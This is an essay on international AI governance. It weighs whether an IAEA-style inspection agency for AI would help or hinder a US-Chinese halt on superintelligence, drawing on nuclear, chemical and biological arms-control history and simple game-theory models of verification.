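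Counting warheads is also a slightly unfair way to judge the agency, since it had no authority over them after Eisenhower's bank failed. Its job was to help keep other countries from getting the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Fischer credits this mostly to how each country saw its own security. It is an open question whether the agency's technical assistance slowed the spread of weapons or helped it along.

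### What the years between 1957 and 1970 show

On the agreement-first reading, the IAEA was a shell until the superpowers came to share a rule between 1958 and 1968. Inspections followed, although the agency's statute had not changed over that decade. The order of events in the NPT talks fits this reading well, since the superpowers agreed that nobody else should have the bomb while the draft treaty's section on inspections was still blank.

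The comparison is imperfect because other things changed at the same time. In 1961 the agency got a new Director General, Sigvard Eklund, a scientist who came to be trusted by both blocs and who trimmed its bureaucracy. Commercial nuclear power also arrived in the 1960s, which gave the agency something to inspect. But even a better-run agency with more reactors to visit would have needed governments to let it in, and Cuba, France and China explain the Soviet change of mind in 1963 better than anything the agency did.

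On the institution-first reading, the NPT worked because it could assign inspections to the IAEA, which had existed for over a decade. When American and Soviet diplomats came to write the treaty's missing article on inspections, both countries already sat on the agency's board, and its staff had inspected reactors since 1962. The diplomats had to argue about Euratom, but they didn't have to create an inspectorate. Latin American governments also assigned safeguards to the IAEA in their own treaty against nuclear weapons, signed in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. That would have been much harder if the agency hadn't already existed.

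The agency's early start probably saved a few years. It still had to write new safeguards for the NPT after the treaty was in force, and many states took years more to accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which had no existing inspectorate, took a little over four years to go from signature to entry into force, and its members built one in that time. A delay like that was bearable in the nuclear case but might not be with AI. If OpenAI automates its research as soon as it expects to, a four-year wait for inspectors could last beyond the point when a halt would do any good.

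The institution-first reading is therefore right about the treaty it concerns, but that treaty bound countries other than the great powers. The IAEA is a good precedent for an agency that two great powers set up early and later use to police everybody else, but it is hardly a precedent for one that restrains the great powers themselves. In the AI race, the two states that would have to found the agency are also the ones that most need restraining.

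### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not been visiting. The weakness of the safeguards was that, in practice, inspectors checked whether a state's declaration was correct but hardly checked whether it was complete.

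The agency's governors responded within months, affirming in February 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. The agency also began to use intelligence from member governments and to take swabs for traces of nuclear material. These methods soon exposed a second country, North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 did not match what it had declared about its plutonium. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the governors reported it to the Security Council.

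The larger reform came in May 1997, when the governors approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The protocol is voluntary, and a state can back out. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

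This is good evidence that a weak agency can grow stronger. In 1991 the IAEA had trained people, laboratories and thirty years of practice, and it sent its first team to Iraq in May, about six weeks after the Security Council's resolution. But having an existing agency may not have saved much time. The Council had to create a new commission from nothing for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and by borrowing experts from governments, it had inspectors in the country in June.

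The conditions for the reform were also unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, the Cold War was over, and the Security Council could agree. The tougher rules applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, and the Protocol came six years after the discovery. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while things went well and gave it more to do after failures, including the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. An AI agency might grow in the same way, but only if people can recover from the first failure, and those most afraid of superintelligence doubt that they could.

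### The test ban: scientists first, and a treaty still waiting

The history of the ban on underground tests is the best case for building the technical core early. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces it to July 1958, when experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. They agreed that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect. Underground tests were harder to identify because they resemble earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts considered a network of 160 to 170 stations that would identify nine in ten earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. The rest would need on-site inspection, and the Soviets estimated 20 such cases a year while the Americans estimated 100.

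Even the distance at which an underground test could be detected was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission built the American bombs, so it had a stake in whether a test ban was judged workable. After the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada in 1957, it announced that instruments had detected the explosion no farther than 400 kilometres away. It changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after seismologists protested.

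By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets were offering three at most. So the two sides banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The lack of agreed verification narrowed the agreement, as the institution-first view would predict. Later events support that view less. By the late 1960s seismologists could have monitored underground tests about as well as Washington had demanded in 1963, if anyone had built the network. But better seismographs did not change the military's desire to test, and no comprehensive ban followed for almost thirty years.

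Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left an experts' meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva established the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design a worldwide system for detecting seismic events. Governments had not yet begun to negotiate a treaty for the group to serve. The group kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s, and a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) covers its thirty-second session.

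They learned mostly by running trials. In 1984 stations around the world sent short summaries of earthquakes over the telex lines of the weather services. In 1991 stations sent full recordings by satellite to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The largest trial started in January 1995, with more than fifty countries taking part and a single prototype centre in Arlington. By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996. The prototype ran until 2000, and its software went to the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna.

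The end of the Cold War brought about the treaty, not the experts. But they had spent twenty years preparing, so they had a tested design ready when the politicians finally wanted one. AI researchers could copy much of this, but the information they would need to exchange is more sensitive. Seismologists were exchanging earthquake records, which gave away few secrets and were useful to science anyway. Companies and governments will guard a data centre's operating records much more closely.

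The treaty has still not come into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) by CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The monitoring network is already operating, with about 300 stations, according to NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that operates six of them. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

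So a monitoring agency can work for decades before its treaty enters into force, but it still needs an agreement. Governments had signed a text that specified what to build, and most had stopped testing. Without the treaty in force, the organisation cannot send anyone to inspect a suspicious site. Its position also depends on the great powers' goodwill, which is fading. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) covers a European Union warning that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

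### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest example supporting the agreement-first view. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. The worldwide convention opened for signature in January 1993, came into force in April 1997, and created its own inspectorate, the OPCW. The convention bans the weapons for everyone, so inspectors have worked inside Russia and the United States as well as in smaller countries. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The IAEA has never supervised comparable disarmament in either country.

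Wasil notes that the OPCW can also launch a challenge inspection with as little as twelve hours' warning. No member has ever asked for one, and the OPCW's record is poorer where a great power had a reason to obstruct it, as in Syria.

This precedent is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. First, although governments built the institution last, they practised verification while they were still negotiating. From the late 1980s, several of them ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find out what an inspector could learn without exposing trade secrets. Second, the superpowers were giving up weapons their generals no longer much valued, whereas nobody in Washington or Beijing thinks of advanced AI in that way.

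The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states agree to a ban and nobody checks that they comply. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no inspectorate. A state that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets signed, became one of the treaty's three depositaries, and then secretly expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described it.

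The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case in arms control for anyone who hopes that a US-Chinese promise would be enough by itself. Still, inspectors might not have caught the Soviets, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and Iraq hid far bulkier equipment from the IAEA. Moscow might also have refused to sign a treaty that required inspections, which would have left no convention at all.

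Adding an inspectorate later has proved hard. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to create one for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats. The convention still has no inspectors after 51 years in force.

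## Why might an agency be useless, or harmful, while the great powers still race?

An AI agency founded during the race would have inspectors but no agreement among the great powers to stop racing. The argument that this would be no better than the biological weapons ban, which is an agreement with no inspectors, has four premises.

1. An inspectorate checks compliance, so without a limit on AI it has nothing to enforce.
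2. Powerful states let foreign inspectors into sensitive places only when restraint already serves them.
3. States that are still racing will give any body they found a mandate that leaves the race alone.
4. Founding the body uses up attention and time that a halt needs.

If all this is true, an IAEA-style body seems useless until the great powers agree to a halt, and perhaps worse than useless.

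The argument combines claims from several works, some of them written in the 1990s about trade and arms control, so it shouldn't be attributed in full to any one author. Among works advocating a treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* comes closest to making the argument. It advises states against smaller steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Both are reasons to hurry, and someone could accept them and still want an agency.

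### Nothing to enforce

An inspector needs a rule to check, but it need not be a limit on AI. If large training runs had to be declared, she could expose false declarations. Brundage suggests bare-minimum safety and security standards, with audits for everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. Auditors might check that chips were not going missing, or that nobody was smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a thumb drive. He thinks governments could agree on this much because hardly anyone wants AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build. Each developer would then know that its rivals were at least meeting the minimum standards, and would have less reason to be reckless.

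Brundage expects such rules to cover only the most egregious risks, so they would make the race less reckless but not end it. He also doubts that inspectors could see everything that matters. In 2025 hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran's uranium enrichment, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector might track the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. Inspectors verifying a halt would face the same problem.

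The argument works only if "limit" means a halt, and the premise is false in that sense, though it is true if "limit" means any rule at all.

### Access on the great powers' terms

The claim about access rests on realism, a school of international relations that explains states' behavior mainly by their fear of one another. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, every state has some power to hurt the others, and none can be certain what the others intend. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. Mearsheimer concludes that they will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals.

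Cooperation is then difficult because states worry about cheating, especially in military matters, where a cheat may gain a decisive advantage before the victim can respond. They also worry about relative gains, meaning whether a rival benefits more than they do. Suppose a joint slowdown would make the United States and China safer by the same amount, but Chinese developers, who trail by months, would use it to catch up. The United States would sign if it looked only at its own safety, but it might refuse if it also compared its position with China's, because it would lose its lead. Trump says he resists guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, which is a similar concern.

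Mearsheimer accepts that rivals make deals. He cites the superpowers' arms control agreements, which he says roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied each side's concerns about cheating. But he thinks the most powerful states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their own power. He concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior", and that the balance of power explains what they appear to achieve. In his view, NATO was basically an American tool for managing the Soviet threat.

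If he is right, Washington and Beijing would admit inspectors only where a visit would do them little harm, or where they had already decided to stop. AI makes a visit riskier for the host. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has narrow uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

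The history of arms control mostly fits the premise. Neither superpower let the IAEA near its weapons, and international inspectors entered American and Russian chemical weapons sites only after both governments had decided to give those weapons up. Iran is a partial exception. As Wasil tells it, whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA investigated and found a violation, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. Negotiations then led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The agency's findings thus helped persuade a reluctant state to let inspectors in. But the pressure came from countries much stronger than Iran, and nobody can put similar pressure on the United States or China.

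The premise is also suspiciously hard to refute, because whenever a state lets inspectors in, a realist can say that restraint must have served that state's interests. The word "already" is therefore important, since a state's view of its interests can change, and an agency might help change it.

Treaty campaigners who use Mearsheimer's theory against an agency have to explain why it does not also count against a treaty. He defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. Organisations with staff and budgets usually embody these rules, but he says the organisations do not make states obey. By his definition, a US-Chinese agreement to halt would also be an institution. If institutions only reflect power, the agreement would be as unable as an agency to restrain a state that wanted to race, and signing it before building an agency would not help.

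Mearsheimer's critics gave institutions more credit. Ruggie, a political scientist at Columbia University, replied in 1995 that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as power in mind when they dealt with the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them at every turn. This is good evidence that a great power can want institutions, though not that institutions restrain it. Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, sides with Mearsheimer. He thinks any realist could accept the institutionalists' statement that institutions "make a significant difference in conjunction with power realities", and he seems to be right. But the statement still allows an AI agency a larger role than Mearsheimer's own summary would, provided that the great powers want something from the agency.

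Whether an agency would be useful during the race depends on how the great powers see the race. Liberal institutionalists, Mearsheimer's main opponents, claim only that institutions can help when both sides would gain from a deal but fear cheating. The race would fit that description if leaders came to see it as *If Anyone Builds It* does, as a race to suicide. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, by contrast, argues that a state in a winner-takes-all contest will regard losing its sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the prospect of destruction no longer deters it. If two governments reasoned this way, they would have little use for an agency that inspects for cheating.

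### A mandate written by racing states

Even if great powers created an agency, they might design it so that it never constrained them. The best-known work on this problem, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), examines the findings of scholars it calls the managerial school. They had found that states usually comply with treaties, for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. They blamed violations mostly on vague wording, a lack of means to comply or unforeseen economic change. They therefore recommended consultation, technical help and transparency, and saw little use for punishment.

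Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether musical rehearsals are worth the money. She compares concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, with concerts in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier pieces. States choose treaties in the same way, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A fair comparison of treaties must therefore account for each treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

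Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and a small model shows why. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and a treaty requires both to cut them by the same proportion. A country that cheats gains something at once, say g. The other country then retaliates by raising its own tariffs for a number of periods, T, each of which costs the cheat an amount c. If a country values next period's income at 95 per cent of this period's, the threat works only when

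c × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ) ≥ g.

As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the loss from each period of retaliation, so the retaliation must last longer. In Downs and colleagues' example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. The deepest cut that any threat can protect is about 37 per cent, and that requires threatening never to cooperate again.

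An AI halt may be harder to enforce than a tariff cut. If a country breaks a tariff agreement, its trading partners can retaliate later, and that threat helps deter cheating. But if cheating on a halt gave one country a decisive and permanent advantage, the others could no longer retaliate effectively, so the threat would not deter it. They would have to catch the violation before the cheater gained that advantage. A halt would therefore need a strong enforcement system, and states that are still racing are the least likely to build one.

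The record of arms control gives the premise some support. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers but let each side's total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Environmental treaties can require just as little. Most of the reduction in the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it.

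An AI treaty could easily fail in the same way. Suppose American and Chinese companies all plan to quadruple the compute used in their largest training runs each year, and the two governments agree to cap the annual increase at fivefold. Inspectors could measure every run and find perfect compliance, even though no company had slowed down.

An agency that followed its likely founders' stated wishes might do useful work, but it would not be trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards complementary, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. It also repeats OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, objects to "burdensome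 regulations" from international bodies and favours governance that will "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some deep agreements have lacked strong enforcement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut the warheads it counted by about 40 per cent. But they doubt that these are fair counterexamples, because the Soviet political system was changing into something else. On this reading, the politics changed first and the deep agreements followed. They say one would not judge NATO's influence by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

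Downs and colleagues show that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence of a treaty's effect. They don't show that a shallow treaty has no effect, though people sometimes read them that way. They write of shallow agreements that "nothing is wrong with this situation in itself". The premise about mandates is probably true of an agency founded in 2026, which implies that the agency would be modest.

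### Attention and time

The claim that an agency would use up what a halt needs has the least evidence behind it. Its supporters can point to a real competition for attention, since a minister with an hour to spare for AI can give it to only one project. Three appeals competed for that attention in September. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), published in *Time* on 17 September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Six days later *Time* published Miotti's call for an immediate prohibition. The next day, as leaders met at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building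 but said that the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

But an agency can crowd out a halt only if governments would otherwise be working on a halt. Neither Trump nor Xi has proposed one, and discussing an agency at their next meeting would most likely displace more talk about guardrails. The two projects also need different people. A few leaders would have to decide on a halt, while engineers, lawyers and middle-ranking diplomats would do most of the work of preparing an agency. The choice is harder for a campaign group with a small staff.

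Time spent on an agency may also prove useful later, as it did when the NPT's drafters could give inspections to the existing IAEA. In the notes to its draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps, in case they are helpful. So even people who advise against those steps evidently think preparing for them is worth some of their colleagues' time.

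### Insufficient or useless?

If the race continues after states create an agency, the agency is insufficient, but it is useless only if it changes nothing that matters, including how likely states are to agree to a halt later and keep to it.

The true parts of the premises about enforcement, access and mandates give good reason to think an agency would be insufficient while the great powers still race. To show that it would be useless, the argument also needs the premise that nothing an agency can do before a halt makes a halt more likely or more durable, and none of the four premises establishes that. The premise about attention would support the claim that an agency is harmful if it were true, but it is the weakest of the four.

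Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a workable halt in time, and that an early agency would raise that chance to 12 per cent. The agency would be insufficient, because the race would still continue in 88 cases out of 100, but hardly anyone who fears superintelligence would call it useless.

Brundage uses Iran to make the same distinction. He supports an "IAEA for AI" and thinks it may be necessary for some purposes, but he notes that Iran was bombed in 2025 even though almost everyone trusted the inspectors' main findings. He adds that the crisis might never have happened if the nuclear deal had still been in place. If so, inspectors were valuable alongside an agreement but could not replace one.

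An agency might influence whether states agree. Downs and colleagues stress punishment, but they also write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. An agency might help change ideas by giving rival governments a common picture of the danger. That is a reason for hope, but not yet a plan, because Downs and colleagues also warn that nobody knows much about how to change a government's preferences on purpose.

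### How an early agency could do harm

In the same illustration, an agency that lowered the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to 8 would be worse than none. It might do so by reassuring people who ought to be worried. Mearsheimer thinks misplaced faith in institutions has done more damage than institutions have done good. His examples are the League of Nations, which failed to deal with German and Japanese aggression in the 1930s, and the failure to stop the war in Bosnia. Inspections gave Iraq cover before 1991. A government could likewise tell its critics that an AI agency's inspectors had visited every large data centre in the country, when they had only counted chips.

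Whether an agency would falsely reassure the public depends largely on what it may publish. An annual report that showed how fast computing power was growing, and stated that no government had agreed to limit it, would be more likely to alarm people than to soothe them. If the racing governments had to approve its reports, the danger would be serious. A halt without inspectors could mislead people even more, because they would think the race was over. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining a ban that had no inspectors.

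A weak mandate could also be hard to change. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution. Its founders reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and provided no way to enforce what remained. Pollution increased. Once such a body exists, members that prefer it weak can block reform wherever decisions must be unanimous.

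Yet weak bodies have become strong ones, and Downs and colleagues describe two. One is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A country that lost a dispute under the agreement could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. American pressure had a lot to do with the change. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it brought.

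The other example is oil pollution at sea. From 1954 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to a rule about equipment, which required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water so that it never mixed with oil. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Ballast tanks are much easier to inspect than what a crew does at night in mid-ocean, and a rule about chips might likewise be easier to check than a rule about what a model can do.

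The IAEA grew stronger too, after Iraq. But the oil regime took 24 years to find a rule that worked, the trade regime took nearly half a century, and an AI agency may not have even 24 years. Its founders could try to speed this up by planning for revision from the start. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a form of international governance built on continual updating and open participation. A small membership might also help, since Downs and colleagues suspect that large bodies tend towards shallow agreements. Neither measure solves the problem of a great power that is content with a weak agency.

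Rival agencies are a further danger. OpenAI has called for a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. If China belonged to neither, it would have good reason to found its own agency, and each agency might then certify its own side's laboratories and cast doubt on the other's.

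Several overlapping bodies, which de Búrca and colleagues call a regime complex, could plausibly govern research or technical standards together, because two bodies can compare results. Shared governance is much less plausible for inspection, because a finding settles a dispute only if both sides trust whoever made it. Bringing China into a single agency would not guarantee restraint either. *The Outsiders*, an essay on states that challenge the existing order, finds that membership of international institutions has historically helped such states gain allies and legitimacy, although it has also shaped the strategies they choose. The easiest precaution is to leave inspection out of any body that only one side has joined.

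Finally, an agency can give governments a reason to postpone decisions. A government that does not want to decide can always ask for another study, especially on technical questions. American bomb-makers understated how far away instruments could detect an underground test, which would have made a test ban look hopeless if seismologists had not protested. Experts could spend years on the common measurements that OpenAI wants, and a minister could call any limit premature until they had finished.

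Governments are already postponing the decision without an agency's help, however, and one excuse they can give is that nobody knows how to verify a halt. An agency that worked on verification would gradually remove that excuse. Its founders could also tie its work to a deadline, for example by requiring members to meet within weeks of a finding that a model had passed an agreed capability level. Members could still do nothing at that meeting, but they would find it harder to claim they were waiting for evidence.

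## Can states agree to stop before they can check on each other?

A government that refuses to halt because nobody can verify a halt may be sincere, though it may also be making an excuse. Suppose an American president became convinced that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. If he stopped American companies while Chinese ones carried on in secret, he would have given up the lead without preventing superintelligence. A Chinese leader would have the same worry about American companies. Each might want a halt and still refuse one until he could check on the other. This is the best reason to develop verification early.

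States can sign an agreement before they are able to verify it, or without ever verifying it. They banned biological weapons without a way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union cheated. A halt on AI would need little verification if both governments feared superintelligence, but much more if either mainly wanted to win the race.

### Information and secrets

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of why self-interested states cooperate through institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted the realists' premise that nobody rules over states, but thought states often miss deals that would benefit them both, much as a buyer may walk away from a sound used car because he can't tell it from a bad one. Even without the power to punish, an institution can help by gathering information about what each state is doing, setting a standard for judging it,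 and making the next deal easier to negotiate. Keohane also thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create, which is a reason to found one before it is urgently needed.

His cases were mostly about trade, money and oil among rich allies, and his theory applies only where states share some interest. Harack and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, writing that without verification states "may find that otherwise desirable deals are unavailable". Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new ways of verifying missiles and political change in Moscow both helped bring about.

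Arms control is rare, even though weapons are expensive and most governments have better uses for the money. This suggests that a lack of information is not the only obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises an explanation from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it puts the state in danger. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn what it does hold. When monitoring exposes too much, a state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

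Monitoring military AI could reveal military secrets. Harack and colleagues consider letting armed forces keep their AI chips in sealed shipping containers at secret locations, with sensors that report any tampering to the rival. The rival could then set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note exactly when each container's sensors detected it. A few such events in different places would reveal where the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors might help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

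Coe and Vaynman's finding supports early work on verification techniques more than an early inspectorate. More inspectors would uncover more cheating, but they would also expose more secrets. A method that reveals only whether a state has complied would help, and such methods take time to invent.

### When each side would rather cheat

We can work out how much verification a halt needs in a simple case where two states each choose whether to halt or race. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the state that receives it.

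| What happens | Score if the winner keeps control of its AI | Score if the winner may lose control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both halt | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The state halts alone | 0 | 0 |

When the winner keeps control, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival halts, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3 by halting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same term to the AI companies.

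Now suppose that both have agreed to halt, and that a cheat gets caught with probability p. The other state then starts racing too, so the cheat earns 1 instead of 4. On average, cheating earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p.

Halting honestly earns 3, which is more than the expected payoff from cheating, 4 − 3p, whenever the chance of being caught, p, is above 1/3. So a halt can hold between two states that are both tempted to cheat, even if most cheating goes undetected.

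That result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 78 per cent. If it were worth 100, the figure would be about 98 per cent. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world should therefore insist on nearly perfect monitoring, unless they also think it would endanger its owner. False alarms also increase the chance of detection needed. With the original prize, if inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten and the accusation restarts the race, the chance of catching a real cheat must exceed 40 per cent. In every case, the detection must come before the cheat has won.

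A treaty changes nothing if cheating can't be detected, so a monitoring agency could determine whether a halt lasts or collapses. An agency might also deter cheating better than national intelligence services that caught just as many cheats, because governments are deterred by their own estimate of the chance of being caught. Spies hide what they can see, so their targets may underestimate them, whereas both sides could test an agency's methods and know roughly how well they worked. But the two governments would still have to agree to stop, because even with monitoring, a state that expects its rival to race anyway does best by racing too.

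In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a pact for states in this position. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and the consequences bad enough that states do better by complying. In the example, a penalty that took one more point from a caught cheat would lower the required chance of detection from 1/3 to 1/4.

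Under her proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. They would not have to share values or negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her list includes a sharp rise in computing power, AI doing much more AI research by itself, and models getting better at manipulating the tests they are given. This is a sensible way to keep the agreement narrow, but some of the signs are harder to see than others. Outsiders can see a new data centre, but only the company knows how much of its research it has automated. Someone would also have to declare that a sign had appeared, and each government would be tempted to deny that it had appeared in its own country. Her pact may therefore need a trusted judge even more than a simple cap on training would.

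Verification cannot make a deal work if one side doesn't want it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If a halt on those terms were worth no more to China than an open race, even certain detection would give it no reason to comply. So an agreement has to offer the trailing state something, such as a chance to catch up, which is what the leading state will least want to give.

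### When winning alone is dangerous

The right-hand column of scores describes what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Racing alone scores only 2, because the winner may lose control of its own AI, while halting together scores 3. Here, a state prefers to halt if it expects its rival to halt, and races only if it fears that its rival will race.

If q is the probability that the rival halts, halting earns 3q on average. Racing earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Halting is therefore better when q is above 1/2. Two states that both want to stop could still race if each thought the other was more likely to race than to halt.

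Monitoring makes halting less risky for states. Suppose an agency would catch either state racing half the time, early enough for the other to join in and earn 1. A state that halts would then be less likely to end up with nothing, and one that races would be less likely to race alone. Halting becomes the better choice once q, the probability a state assigns to its rival halting, exceeds 1/4. An agency could also raise q by truthfully reporting that the rival had stopped.

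Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They see three dangers in those premises. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leading country's data centres first. An AI that improved fast enough to overpower every other country's military would probably be very hard to control. And whoever did control it could overpower the rest of their own country too, so an American victory might end American democracy.

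In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, a state scores 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those scores, a state should halt if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

Another of their examples shows why a frightened government might race anyway. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Monitoring that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if no one in Washington cared about humanity as a whole.

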